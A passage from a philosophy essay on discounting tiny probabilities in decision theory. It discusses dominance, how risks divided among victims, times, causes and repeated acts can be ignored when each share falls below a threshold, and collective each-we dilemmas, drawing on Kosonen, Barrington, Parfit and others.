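Monton has two replies to the charge that ignoring small probabilities conflicts with dominance. According to Kosonen, he suggests adding dominance as a separate rule, and he argues that the conflict should not count against discounting because expected utility theory violates dominance too.

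Adding dominance works well in the hospital case, because discounting makes the two options equal and dominance then favors running the test. The ferry case is harder. Naive discounting ranks plan A higher while dominance ranks plan B higher, so dominance has to take precedence. Kosonen considers first discarding every dominated option and then using some version of discounting to choose among the rest. She thinks this looks ad hoc, but allows that some people may accept the extra complexity because the results fit their intuitions better.

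The procedure also gives bad results. Suppose there is a third ferry plan, C, that saves five people for certain and has a 0.04 chance of saving a sixth. Both of its outcomes are probable enough to count, so it scores 5.04. With all three plans available, the coordinator discards A because B dominates it, then chooses C over B, by 5.04 to 5. If B were not available, she would choose A over C, by 5.05 to 5.04. Her choice between A and C therefore depends on whether B is available, even though she rejects B. When she has all three plans, she also picks the one with the lowest expected number of lives saved. B's score is still wrong after she discards A, because it leaves out the people B would save in state 2.

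Monton's other reply relies on events that are possible but have a probability of zero. Imagine that someone throws a perfectly sharp dart at a board, and that a child will escape malaria if it lands on one particular point. The dart must land somewhere, but the board has infinitely many points, and the probability of hitting any particular one is zero. Throwing the dart therefore has the same expected utility as not throwing it, even though it might save the child and can do no harm. Alan Hájek gives the example of a coin tossed forever. One prospect sends a person to heaven if the coin lands heads every time, and another sends her to hell if it does. Both have an expected utility of zero, though anyone would prefer the first.

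Hájek replies that expected utility theory could leave ties open and let dominance settle them, rather than treat such options as equally good. But Kosonen shows that this conflicts with continuity, one of the theory's standard axioms. Suppose one prospect pays $10 if the coin lands heads forever, another pays $1 if it does, and a third is a certain loss of $10. By dominance, the first is better than the second, which is better than the third. Continuity then requires that some gamble between the first and the third, with a high enough chance of the first, be better than the second. But no such gamble exists, because any chance of losing $10 makes the gamble's expected value negative, while the second prospect's is zero.

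Monton is therefore right that expected utility theory has trouble with dominance. But discounting has the same trouble with continuity, and Kosonen shows that this trouble arises even when every state has a positive probability. Suppose two rescue plans differ only in a state too improbable to count, where the first saves 100 people and the second saves 99. Both plans have a good chance of saving ten people and a good chance of saving nobody. If dominance breaks the tie, the first plan is better. But any risk that the first plan will be canceled, however slight, lowers its chance of saving ten and so makes it worse than the second.

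The zero-probability cases also give Monton less support than he needs. Kosonen notes that dominance principles usually cover only states with a positive probability. Expected utility theory never violates dominance in that form, but naive and lexical discounting do. The difference matters in practice because hospitals face decisions like whether to offer the free blood test, but not choices involving a perfectly sharp dart. If hospitals ran the test on eight billion people, they could expect to save 800.

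## One act's risk divided among victims, times and causes

Suppose a machine is certain to kill exactly one of two million people, each equally likely to be the victim. Each person's chance of dying is one in two million. If the threshold t is one in a million, the operator may therefore treat each person's death as though it could not happen, even though someone is certain to die. The same problem arises for every threshold when the group has more than 1/t people. For Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000, a town of just over 10,000 people is large enough.

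If the operator ignores each person's possible death separately, he has no outcomes left to evaluate, because somebody dies in every one. If the machine instead spares everyone one time in a thousand, he ignores all two million possible deaths and considers only the outcome in which nobody dies. He concludes that the machine is perfectly safe, which is the same mistake as separately ignoring each of a million ways of killing a town.

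Few people would defend this conclusion, and the operator should consider the chance that somebody dies. Kosonen quotes Derek Parfit's remark that people can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when they may affect a very large number of people. However, people who call a risk negligible often mean the risk to one person. A driver thinks about a pedestrian, and a regulator looks at the person most exposed to a pollutant. They need to know when they may consider only that person's risk.

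Some risk analysts have proposed ignoring a risk if nobody could ever establish whether it had led to harm. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply with an example from Hansson, in which three substances each add half a percentage point to a person's chance of dying. If a thousand people are exposed to each, each substance kills about five. Almost nobody exposed to the first would have died otherwise, so doctors can tell who its victims were. Ten people exposed to the second would have died anyway, so doctors know only that it caused about five of the fifteen deaths. A hundred people exposed to the third would have died anyway, and the five extra deaths can't be distinguished from ordinary variation. The added danger is the same in all three cases, so the difficulty of tracing a death is no reason to ignore the risk.

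### Celebratory Gunfire

Kosonen gives a case in which principles conflict because the risk to each person differs from the risk to the group. Someone at a celebration fires a gun into the air above a crowd, and everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement. The falling bullet has a negligible chance of hitting any particular person but will probably hit somebody.

Suppose the crowd has a million people and the bullet has a 90% chance of killing one of them. Each person's risk is then 0.9 in a million, just below a threshold of one in a million. In the table, the excitement is worth ten cents a person, and a death counts as a loss of $6 million, which is Adler's figure.

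| | Value of the excitement | Cost of the risk at full weight | Cost of the risk with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person in the crowd | $0.10 | $5.40 | $0 |
| The whole crowd | $100,000 | $5,400,000 | $5,400,000 |

If every risk counts at full weight, the shot is a bad prospect for each person and for the crowd. Ignoring risks below t makes it a good prospect for each person, though a terrible one for the crowd. People who ignored those risks and thought only of themselves would vote for the shot unanimously. By ex ante Pareto, an option that is a better prospect for everyone is better, so someone who accepts both the threshold and ex ante Pareto has to approve of the shot. Kosonen concludes that people who discount small probabilities should give up ex ante Pareto. Otherwise they would have to permit arbitrarily severe harms for little or no benefit.

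A defender of thresholds could try to keep ex ante Pareto by applying t only to the overall result and giving each person's own risk its full weight. The shot is then worse for everyone and worse overall, as ex ante Pareto requires. But this approach violates the principle in other cases. Suppose the blood test with a one in ten million chance of saving a patient's life costs her one cent. At $6 million a life, the test is worth 60 cents to her, and it affects nobody else. Someone who applies t to the overall result ignores that benefit and recommends saving the cent, although the test is the better prospect for the only person affected.

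Kosonen considers the gap between what is good for each person and what is good overall a drawback of discounting. She thinks it is sometimes fine to consider only particular people, as parents do when they choose for their child. Bounded theories that judge populations by their total well-being share this drawback, since they also conflict with ex ante Pareto. But their conflict arises near the limit of value, whereas a threshold leads to conflict with one gun and a large crowd.

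Jacob Nebel has defended ex ante Pareto, restricted to people who face equal risks, by adding one person at a time. The principle seems undeniable when only one person is involved. If it holds for some number of people, adding one more who also gets the better prospect should not make it false, so it holds for any number. Kosonen answers that one more person can make it false, because the chance that somebody is affected grows with each person added. Suppose each person in a small crowd has a one in ten million chance of being killed by the bullet. With nine people, the chance that it kills somebody is nine in ten million, which is below t. A tenth person raises the chance to one in a million, which is just enough to count.

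This answer is consistent, but it means firing the gun is a good idea with nine people present and a bad one with ten, although each person faces the same prospect in both cases. Making the threshold vague, as Kosonen suggests, would only make it unclear which extra person makes the difference.

### One village at a time

Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that the size of the population must affect what counts as negligible. If 10^20 people each faced a one in a trillion lifetime risk of death, about 100 million of them would die, yet Martin Peterson wrote that nobody seems to doubt that a risk of that size is negligible. If only 100 people each faced a one in 10,000 risk, they should expect 0.01 deaths, so ignoring the risk would be less obviously wrong.

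Suppose, then, that we may ignore a one in a billion risk of death if fewer than 1,000 people each face it, which keeps the chance that anybody dies below one in a million. A regulator is deciding whether to license a food additive that would expose all eight billion people on Earth to that risk. If she assesses it for one group of 500 people at a time, she finds a one in two million chance of a death in the first group and ignores it. She does the same for the other 16 million groups and licenses the additive, which will kill about eight people.

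Lundgren and Stefánsson present this as a dilemma. If people apply the threshold locally, they will ignore a practically certain death, although the threshold was meant to set aside only things that would almost surely make no difference. If they apply it globally, they have to consider the whole population over time, which no one with limited knowledge can do. If they may choose between the two, whether a risk is negligible depends on their choice. A limit on expected value instead of probability doesn't help, because expected deaths in each village are only 0.0000005.

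Ordinary expected deaths avoid the conflict because they add up. The regulator can multiply 0.0000005 by 16 million villages and get eight, the same number she would get by starting with the whole world. If she applies a threshold to each village, she rounds each figure down to zero and gets a worldwide total of zero.

Whether anybody could apply a threshold globally depends on how much the regulator must consider. She can calculate the risk from one additive by multiplying the number of people who would eat it by the danger to each. But Lundgren and Stefánsson think she must also consider the long run and what other people are likely to do, including which other chemicals they will introduce. Perhaps not even an ideally rational person could do that, since the future may not be settled yet. They have a good reason for requiring this much. If it is wrong to judge each village separately because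 the deaths add up, it is hard to see why she may judge each additive separately. A defender of thresholds who wants to limit the calculation to one additive needs a reason that wouldn't also justify limiting it to one village.

Aven and Seif replied that much of the debate had relied on probability-based frameworks, and they also considered uncertainty-based perspectives on risk. They defended the de minimis principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice" (quoted by Stefánsson and Lundgren). Stefánsson and Lundgren responded by clarifying their argument and asking whether a threshold for knowledge could save the principle.

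Their original paper already considers one way to account for the strength of the evidence behind a probability. Someone may assign a probability of one half to heads because she has excellent evidence that a coin is fair, or because she knows only that it has either two heads or two tails. The number is the same, but she can be much more confident in it in the first case. People could therefore agree to ignore small probabilities only when good evidence supports them. Lundgren and Stefánsson answer that the dilemma arises at every level of confidence for which people set a threshold. This seems right about the additive, because even if its risk to each person were very well established, the 16 million village assessments would still leave out eight deaths. Aven and Seif's claim that the principle is useful in practice could still be true if officials use it only as a first filter and check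 the total afterward.

### Days, hours and mechanisms

A risk to just one person can be divided too. Suppose a landlord installs a boiler that has a one in 1,000 chance of killing his tenant over the coming year, with the risk spread evenly. If the threshold t is one in a million, whether the risk counts as negligible depends on whether he considers the whole year or a short enough part of it, such as an hour.

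| Chance that the boiler kills the tenant | Probability | Below one in a million? |
|---|---|---|
| At some time this year | 1 in 1,000 | No |
| On a particular day | 1 in 365,000 | No |
| On a particular day, through one of ten equally likely faults | 1 in 3.65 million | Yes |
| In a particular hour | 1 in 8.76 million | Yes |

If he considers her death in each hour separately, he ignores all 8,760 possibilities and concludes that she will certainly survive the year. Installing the boiler was a single act, but he can make its danger seem to disappear by dividing the risk into hours.

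A threshold therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies a period. According to the University of Delaware's *Concept of a De Minimis Risk*, American agencies often ignore an added risk of one in a million over a 70-year lifetime. Buffon's threshold was one in 10,000 for a single day. Spread evenly over 70 years, the agencies' figure comes to about one in 26 billion a day, which is about 2.6 million times stricter than Buffon's. It would be only a hundred times stricter if both covered the same period.

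The landlord could avoid the problem by considering the chance that the boiler ever kills his tenant. This is a natural quantity to use, because she can die only once and the total does not depend on how he divides up time. But he could still divide it among the boiler's faults, and if he found enough of them, the risk from each would fall below t.

Smith gives an example of division by cause. A homeowner wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 similar houses has asbestos in the walls, blue in half of those houses and brown in the other half, and the two kinds are equally dangerous. Suppose the threshold t is one in 15,000. The chances of releasing blue dust and of releasing brown dust are each one in 20,000, so the homeowner may ignore each. But the chance of releasing asbestos dust of either kind is one in 10,000, which the homeowner must not ignore. As Lundgren and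 Stefánsson (2023) explain in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, this happens because the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities add up, so two risks below the threshold can combine into one above it.

Smith points out that choosing the more detailed description for its extra information doesn't solve the homeowner's problem. He would drill on that description, but a still more detailed one would cover more than the color of the asbestos. The drill may release plaster, wood or concrete, in many different quantities and mixtures. A full enough description contains millions of outcomes, including the harmless ones, each with a probability below t. The homeowner would then ignore everything that could happen and have no way to decide.

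The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* says that a definition of de minimis risk should reflect the possibility of multiple sources of risk. One way is to lower the threshold as the number of sources rises. With two kinds of asbestos, the homeowner would halve t to one in 30,000, and both kinds would count. Barrington argues that no such adjustment can work in general.

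### Barrington's three commanders

Barrington imagines two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who have an absolute duty not to kill civilians and who each want to test a missile. Each missile has a 0.004 chance of going astray, and t is 0.003. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 people in it. If Doris's does, it is equally likely to hit either of two buildings, one with 99 people in it and the other with 101.

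Boris has to count the 0.004 chance of killing 100 people, so he may not fire. Doris has a 0.002 chance of killing 99 people and a 0.002 chance of killing 101. She may ignore both chances, so she may fire. Expected deaths are 0.4 in each case, and the difference between the buildings does not justify treating the two commanders differently.

Barrington stresses that we can't solve this case by finding the right description, as we might hope to do in the asbestos case, which involved two descriptions of one wall. Boris and Doris are in different situations, and each has described theirs correctly. With enough different buildings, Doris could even ignore every possible result of a test that was certain to kill.

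The suggested adjustment would halve Doris's threshold to 0.0015, because her missile can go astray in two ways. Both possibilities would then count, and she could not fire. Barrington answers with a third commander, Morris, whose missile has slightly less than a 0.003 chance of going astray. He may ignore that chance and fire. Now suppose that if the test succeeds, Morris will also win one of a thousand different prizes. Each prize has a probability of about 0.001, so every possible outcome falls below the threshold and he has none left to consider. To take the prizes into account, he has to lower the threshold, t, below 0.001. But then the chance of killing civilians also counts, and he may no longer fire. Adding the prizes therefore makes the test impermissible, even though they only make success more valuable and don't change the danger to civilians.

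Chad Lee-Stronach instead proposes ignoring a possibility only if it is improbable compared with the most probable alternative, so at least that one is always considered. Smith objects that if a homeowner divides the results of drilling into millions of roughly equally probable outcomes, none is much less probable than another, so the threshold doesn't let him ignore any of them.

Barrington adds that describing the safe outcomes in more detail changes the ratio. Suppose an act has a 0.002 chance of killing and a 0.998 chance of being safe, and that we may ignore any outcome less than 0.003 times as probable as the most probable alternative. The ratio is about 0.002, so the act is permitted. If we divide the safe outcome into two equally probable ones, say by whether it rains the next day, each has a probability of 0.499. The ratio is now about 0.004, so adding the detail about the weather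 makes the act forbidden.

Barrington concludes that sensitivity to how we divide the possibilities seems to be a deep feature of discounting. The conclusion is convincing for views on which people ignore improbable states one at a time, but other versions of discounting need separate treatment.

### Three repairs

A defender of thresholds could treat equally good outcomes as one outcome, add up probabilities before comparing them with t, or ignore only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes. The table shows which kinds of division each repair stops.

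| How somebody divides the risk | Treating equally good outcomes as one | Adding probabilities first | Ignoring only the extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among victims or causes, with equally bad results | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Among slightly different results, such as 99 and 101 deaths | Doesn't stop it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Among different kinds of harm, such as death and paralysis | Doesn't stop it | Only if the total includes both | Stops it |
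| Among separate assessments, such as one for each village | Doesn't stop it | Only if the total covers everyone | Only if the ranking covers everyone |

The first repair is already part of naive discounting as Kosonen describes it, which treats two outcomes as different only if the chooser prefers one to the other. If all two million possible deaths are equally bad, the machine's operator has only one outcome to consider, a death, and it is certain. The homeowner likewise has one outcome in which he breathes asbestos. But if he slightly prefers breathing brown dust to blue, there are two outcomes again, and he may ignore both. John Broome's similar principle distinguishes outcomes only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one. That would rule out a whim about colors, but preferring 99 deaths to 101 is rational, so Doris may still fire.

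Exactly equal outcomes are also rare. The operator's victims have different numbers of years left to live. A tenant killed in December has lived eleven months longer than if she had been killed in January, so the landlord can again treat her death in each hour as a separate outcome. Merging roughly equal outcomes doesn't help. If 100 deaths are roughly as bad as 101, and 101 as 102, repeating this step would merge 100 deaths with a million. To prevent that, we would have to divide outcomes into bands, and a boundary could fall between Doris's 99 and 101.

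Kosonen mentions that when every outcome is below the threshold, people might lower the threshold until something counts. That would deal with the machine that always kills, even if each death were slightly different, but not with the machine that spares everyone one time in a thousand. With the second machine, the outcome in which nobody dies is already above the threshold, so the operator has no reason to lower it.

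Adding probabilities before applying the threshold t works better. Barrington himself suggests this in his conclusion, saying that people can avoid the problem by considering an act's total probability of violating a duty instead of the probability of each state in which it would violate one. The operator then considers the chance that the machine kills anybody, the landlord considers the chance that the boiler ever kills the tenant, and Doris finds the same 0.004 chance of killing civilians as Boris. Morris's chance stays slightly below 0.003 with or without the prizes, so he may fire in both cases.

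This repair requires a decision about which chances to add together. Suppose an operation has a 0.002 chance of killing a patient and a 0.002 chance of paralyzing her, and t is again 0.003. The surgeon may ignore both risks if she adds up deaths and paralyses separately, but not if she adds up all grave harms. She could avoid this choice by using stochastic discounting, which adds up the chances of everything at least as bad as a given result. The chance of a result at least as bad as paralysis is 0.004, which is above t. The chance of death is only 0.002, so she treats it as another chance of paralysis. She then takes the danger into account, but not how much worse death would be.

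The total also leaves out how many people would die. Barrington imagines a car with a device that would set off the world's nuclear weapons if the driver hit someone. The chance that the trip kills anybody is the same as in an ordinary car. If that chance is below t, someone who applies the threshold to it will be equally willing to drive either car. Adding probabilities prevents people from ignoring a large probability by dividing it into small ones, but they can't use the total alone to judge when a small probability is too serious to ignore.

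Tail discounting, which ignores a total probability of t at each end of the ranking from worst to best, is the hardest of the three to get around. With t at one in a million, the operator whose machine always kills removes the two worst deaths and the two least bad ones, but all the remaining outcomes are still deaths. The landlord removes only a thousandth of the tenant's one in 1,000 risk, however finely he divides the year. With t at 0.003, Boris removes three quarters of his 0.004 chance of killing 100 people, while Doris removes her whole chance of killing 101 and half her chance of killing 99. Each is left with a chance of about 0.001, or about 0.1 expected deaths. The results for the two missiles are now nearly the same, but each is only about a quarter of the missile's actual expected deaths.

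Barrington's argument therefore does not defeat every version of discounting, because tail discounting does not ignore states one at a time, as his commanders do. But tail discounting does not restore ex ante Pareto. For one member of the crowd, being hit by the bullet is the worst possible outcome and has a probability below t, so she ignores it. For the crowd as a whole, the probability of a death is 0.9, and subtracting one in a million from that makes no noticeable difference. Better rules for dividing up a single prospect do not resolve this conflict, because each person's prospect is already complete.

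The regulator has the same problem if she ranks the results for each village separately, because a death is an improbable extreme in every village. She avoids this only by ranking the results for everyone the additive will reach together. A defender of thresholds can reasonably require that, but must then accept that a tiny risk per person does not show that an act's risk is negligible. A one in a billion risk to each person may be negligible when someone drives past one pedestrian, but it is not negligible when eight billion people eat an additive.

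Even this requirement works only if it is clear what counts as one act. The regulator could issue a separate license for each village, and each license would carry a one in two million chance of killing somebody.

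## Small risks that add up over many acts and many people

A regulator who licenses an additive village by village can still assess all the villages together, because there is only one product. Often, though, the risks come from many separate acts, not from one act that has been divided up. Suppose a firm delivers parcels by drone, and each flight has a one in two million chance that the drone will fall and kill somebody. The firm decides on each flight when an order comes in, and no flight affects the next. If the threshold t is one in a million, the firm may ignore the danger on every flight.

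If p is the chance that one flight kills somebody, the chance of at least one fatal accident in n independent flights is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Number of flights | Chance of at least one fatal accident | Expected deaths | Expected deaths if the firm ignores each flight's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 million | 0.0000005 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 5% | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2,000,000 | 63% | 1 | 0 |
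| 10,000,000 | 99.3% | 5 | 0 |

Suppose a parachute would prevent these accidents and cost one cent a flight. Using one on all ten million flights would cost $100,000 and save about five lives. But a firm that ignores every risk below t has no reason to spend the cent on any particular flight.

A lower threshold only postpones the problem. If each act's chance of causing a death is just below Monton's threshold of one in two quadrillion, it takes about nine quadrillion acts to make a death 99% likely. No delivery firm will ever perform that many acts, but eight billion people acting once a second would do so in about two weeks.

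### Isaacs's objection and the reply

In *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016), Yoaav Isaacs objects to Nicholas Smith that permission to ignore improbable outcomes, combined with reasoning by dominance, can lead people to take huge risks for tiny rewards.

Ignoring a small risk in each separate act could justify a series of acts that almost certainly kills someone. Suppose a firm earns one cent from each drone flight, and each flight has a tiny chance of killing someone. If the firm ignores that chance, making each flight is better than not making it, whatever happens on the others. So flying every time seems better than never flying. But after ten million flights, the firm has earned $100,000 and almost certainly killed somebody. The reasoning would be the same if each flight earned a thousandth of a cent.

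Nicholas Smith allows the threshold to differ between decisions, so he could set it below one in two million for drones. But a firm with safer drones and more flights would face the same problem, unless the threshold fell as the number of flights rose.

Kosonen reports that Smith and Monton both reply that a person must evaluate relevantly similar choices together. If the total probability of the bad result is above t, she must not ignore it in any of them. The drone firm then has to consider a 99.3% chance of a death, so it buys the parachutes. This is the right result, but the reply needs an account of which choices are relevantly similar.

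### Which choices belong together

Some ways of grouping risks look natural. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests that someone who puts on a seat belt for a 500-mile drive is following a general commitment to wearing seat belts, rather than responding to that drive's one in a million risk of death. The commitment reduces a lifetime risk of about one in 100. But if she rode in a car only once in her life, the belt would protect her just as well on that ride, and the lifetime risk would no longer explain why she should wear it.

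Other cases have no natural grouping. Suppose a man flies a drone over a park five times. His neighbor flies a drone once, lets off a firework, fells a tree, throws a javelin and drives to the coast. Each of these acts has a one in two million chance of killing a bystander, so each man's total is about one in 400,000. If we add up risks only across acts of the same kind, the first man has to consider the danger, but his neighbor may ignore it just because his acts are more varied.

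If we instead grouped all the acts by which a person might kill someone, hardly anything would be negligible. A driver who makes ten short trips a week for fifty years makes 26,000 trips. If each has a one in 100 million chance of killing someone, the chance that at least one of them does is about one in 3,800.

This is especially awkward for people who think a death is worse than any number of headaches and need a threshold to justify driving to the pharmacy. If t is one in 50 million and a woman will make three such drives in her life, their total risk is about one in 33 million. That is above the threshold, so she is not permitted to ignore it and therefore not permitted to make any of the drives, which is the result the threshold was meant to prevent.

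It is also unclear whether to count past and future choices. Trips that ended safely can no longer hurt anyone, so it would be odd to count them. But if only present and future trips count, a woman of ninety on her last drive may ignore a risk to a pedestrian that her granddaughter, with decades of driving ahead, must take into account, even though the pedestrian is in equal danger from both.

Kosonen notes that Smith and Monton's approach assumes rational people can commit themselves to future choices. Many people can't be sure they can, but it is hard to see why this matters to the pedestrian. Driving carefully today lowers her risk by the same amount whether or not the driver is careful tomorrow.

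What the person learns along the way can matter too. Martin Smith describes a pile of 10 million pills, one of them poisoned and the rest painkillers. If t is one in five million, someone may hand a pill to a friend with a headache. Suppose she then hands out pills to strangers, considering each pill separately. If she never hears what happened to anyone, each pill still has a one in ten million chance of being the poisoned one, so she may hand out the whole pile, which is certain to kill somebody. If she hears each time that the person is well, the remaining pills become more likely to be poisoned, and after five million she has to stop. She therefore has to stop earlier when she learns that everyone is well than when she learns nothing. Evaluating all the pills together avoids this, but only if she counts the ones she has not yet decided to hand out.

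Considering the whole series of decisions to which a choice belongs may also leave little reason to have a threshold. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that when people think about this series, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. This argument matters only to the extent that the series should guide each choice, but Smith and Monton already assume in their reply that it should.

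### Jackson and Smith's two skiers

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith used a pair of acts to argue against absolute duties. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. He may be trying to kill them, or he may not know about the danger. An absolutist who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally, but who allows for uncertainty, will say that we may shoot if the chance that the skier is innocent is low enough.

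Suppose "low enough" means below 5%. Two skiers on two mountains each threaten a different group of ten people, and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. We may shoot the first, and we may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 8%, so we may not shoot both.

A 5% threshold is far higher than any we would use for driving, but the same thing happens with tiny probabilities. If the threshold t is one in 50 million, and each of two trips has a one in 60 million chance of killing someone, a driver is allowed to make either trip but not both, because together they have a one in 30 million chance. This advice is hard to act on, because once she has made the first trip without hurting anyone, the second still has only a one in 60 million chance of killing someone.

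Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch published an answer in 2008. They argued that duties of this kind protect individuals, so we should consider how likely each skier is to be innocent rather than how likely it is that at least one of them is. On this view, we may shoot both, and the contradiction disappears. Barrington lists the three among those who propose that absolutists ignore small chances of violating a duty.

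This answer also suggests grouping together acts that endanger the same person. The risks from two drives would add up only if both passed the same pedestrian. But someone faced with a thousand such skiers would then be allowed to shoot them all, expecting about forty to be innocent. The drone firm could likewise ignore the risk from all ten million flights if each endangered different people. An absolutist who adopts this answer avoids conflicting advice about pairs of acts, but has to permit a series of acts long enough that it will almost certainly kill somebody innocent.

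### Parfit on votes and reactors

In the cases so far, one person or firm performed all the acts. In an election, each voter acts only once, and the chance that her vote changes the result may be tiny. Some philosophers have concluded that she can ignore it. Barrington cites Miller and Sartorius, who argued in 1979 that it is often rational and moral to leave such efforts to others. He also cites Allen Buchanan, who argued the same year that even if all workers would gain from a revolution, each may have no self-interested reason to join, because each one's chance of making it succeed is negligible.

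In *Correspondence*, a letter to *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, Parfit (1981) argued against ignoring such chances, because people who do so will wrongly conclude that they have no reason to vote or contribute to public goods. A large enough benefit can make up for a small chance. Suppose one candidate's health policy would save 10,000 lives, and one vote has a one in 100 million chance of deciding the election. The vote is then worth 0.0001 expected lives, or $600 at $6 million a life, which is a good return on an hour spent in line. If t is one in a million, the vote counts as worth nothing because its chance of deciding the election is below the threshold.

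In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit called ignoring tiny chances one of five mistakes in moral mathematics. He thought it was usually acceptable to ignore them, except when the stakes are very high or people will take the chance very many times. In those cases, he wrote, "each tiny chance should be taken to be just what it is".

He illustrated this with nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. Each of a reactor's components might have that chance of failing and causing a catastrophe on any given day. With a thousand such components in each of a hundred reactors, people would take the risk 100,000 times a day. After ten days, there would be a 63% chance that a catastrophe had happened.

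It is possible to accept one of Parfit's two exceptions without the other. If high stakes alone are enough, the mugger's victim has to take him seriously, so a defender of thresholds will reject that exception. They could still accept the one for repeated chances, and the reactor and drone cases show why people should. This exception does not help the mugger much, because repetition makes a result likely only if the chances are sufficiently independent. Kosonen imagines an enormous number of people who all face the mugging. The mugger either has magical powers or doesn't, so even if they all pay, the chance that any of them is rewarded is still tiny.

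### The asteroid

Kosonen combines high stakes with many agents in an example where an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless somebody stops it. There are many defense systems, each with a tiny chance of success, and using one has a small downside. If enough operators try, one of them will very probably succeed.

Suppose the asteroid's impact would kill all eight billion people, and ten million systems each have an independent one in two million chance of stopping it. If every operator tries, the chance of success is 99.3%, the same as the drone firm's chance of killing somebody. The table shows what one operator's attempt adds.

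| What the other operators do | Chance that her attempt makes the difference | Expected lives her attempt saves | Expected lives with t at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of them try | 1 in 2 million | 4,000 | 0 |
| They all try | About 1 in 300 million | About 27 | 0 |

If she ignores improbable states, she ignores the one in which her attempt makes the difference. She then counts only the downside of trying, so she does nothing, whatever the others do. If the other operators reason the same way, no one tries and the asteroid hits.

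In what Parfit called an *each-we dilemma*, if each person does better by a theory's standards, all of them together do worse by those standards. Kosonen points out that this differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where people do badly because each pursues something different. Even if the operators were perfectly impartial, wanted the same thing and accepted the same moral theory, everyone on Earth would still die. An operator who counts small chances at full weight avoids this problem, because 27 expected lives easily outweigh the burden of saving them.

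Versions of discounting treat this case differently. Under tail discounting, which ignores only the best and worst extremes, whether an attempt counts depends on how likely the Earth is to survive. If the asteroid is otherwise certain to hit, an operator acting alone has no reason to try, because survival is an improbable extreme that she ignores. Once two others are trying, survival has about a one in a million chance, which is enough for any further attempt to count. If there is even a one in 1,000 chance that the asteroid will miss anyway, survival is already too probable to ignore, and every attempt counts in full.

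This is better than giving up, but it makes the value of an attempt depend strangely on how likely survival already was. An operator who can raise the chance of survival by one in two million has a strong reason to do so if that chance was already one in 1,000, but no reason if it was zero.

### A collective test and its cost

Kosonen thinks that people who discount small probabilities can escape each-we dilemmas only by accepting what she calls *Collective Difference-Making*. This principle requires them to take other people's choices into account and consider whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. Together, the asteroid's operators have a chance well above negligible, so none of them may ignore her own chance.

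One way to apply the test is to lower the threshold until the dilemma disappears, but a modest reduction isn't enough. Suppose the operators lower t to one in ten million. Each attempt makes the others less likely to be needed, so once about 3.2 million operators are trying, the chance that one more will make the difference is below t. The rest stay idle, and the Earth has an 80% chance of surviving instead of 99.3%.

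The other way is to add up everyone's chances and forbid anyone to ignore her own if the total is above t. This extends Smith and Monton's reply from one person to many by treating everyone's choices as though one person faced them all in turn. Under this rule, all ten million operators try.

The test needs a justification, because an operator controls only her own system. Some philosophers think that groups have reasons to act even if their members have never coordinated, and that each member has a reason to do her part. Another justification comes from evidential decision theory, on which one should choose the act with the best expected outcome, given that one chooses it. If the operators think alike, one operator's decision to try is evidence that the others will try too. Kosonen notes that this justification fails if her choice is only weak evidence about theirs.

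Even if the test has a good justification, it has a drawback. Suppose there is only one defense system, with the same one in two million chance of stopping the asteroid. Under the test, its operator should let the asteroid hit because she has no group to join. Yet her attempt would save 4,000 expected lives. If ten million others were also trying, her attempt would save only 27, but under the test she should then act.

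In the first case, all the operators aim at the same asteroid. In Kosonen's second case, a separate asteroid threatens each of many planets, and each planet has one defense system with a tiny chance of success. Suppose there are ten million planets and the odds are the same as before. If every operator tries, about five planets should survive. If each operator considers only her own planet's chance and treats it as negligible, nobody tries and all the planets are probably destroyed.

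To prevent this, the operator on Earth has to consider the others. Whether she should try to save the Earth then depends on whether beings in distant galaxies, who can't affect the Earth, face similar choices. This violates separability, because she can't affect those beings or their choices. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) extends the worry to events in ancient Egypt for views that reject fanaticism in general.

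Kosonen allows that giving up separability may not seem especially bad, because separability also conflicts with stochastic dominance. But that conflict arises in a case where nearby and distant results are correlated. The collective test violates separability even when the results are independent, which she suggests may be worse.

There is also no satisfactory limit on which agents to count. If the operator considers only people alive today, those people may face an each-we dilemma with future generations. If she considers only those working with her on a common project, that group may face one with everybody else. Counting more agents prevents more of these dilemmas, but makes her choice depend on more strangers. With enough agents, she may never be able to ignore any risk. It is unclear, too, whether small children, animals or possible aliens count as agents.

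Someone deciding whether to ignore a tiny risk will rarely know how many tiny risks other people face. Suppose she gives a very small probability to the possibility that countless others have choices like hers. Kosonen points out that either response to this possibility supports itself, because ignoring it leaves a small group, which makes her right to ignore it, while taking it seriously gives an enormous group, which makes her right to take it seriously.

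Kosonen leaves these difficulties unresolved because her argument does not depend on solving them. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023), she argues that ignoring small chances does not undermine the case for giving priority to the far future. One objection to that case is that a single person has only a negligible chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the collective test is plausible, the objection fails, since people together have a much better chance. If the test is implausible, thresholds are implausible too, because they lead to each-we dilemmas.

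The same choice arises for the driver on her way to the library. If a country's drivers make 100 million short trips a day, each with a one in 100 million chance of killing someone, together they can expect to kill one person a day, or 365 a year. Every driver may ignore her share of this risk unless we apply the collective test, which lets none of them ignore it.

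## Why threshold views can be led into sure losses

The drone firm went wrong by making the same choice millions of times. Someone with a threshold can go wrong in only two choices, because a risk she ignores at first may become too large to ignore once she learns more. Kosonen (2024) argues in *Probability discounting and money pumps* that a trader can use this to make her pay for something she could have kept for free.

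### Independence

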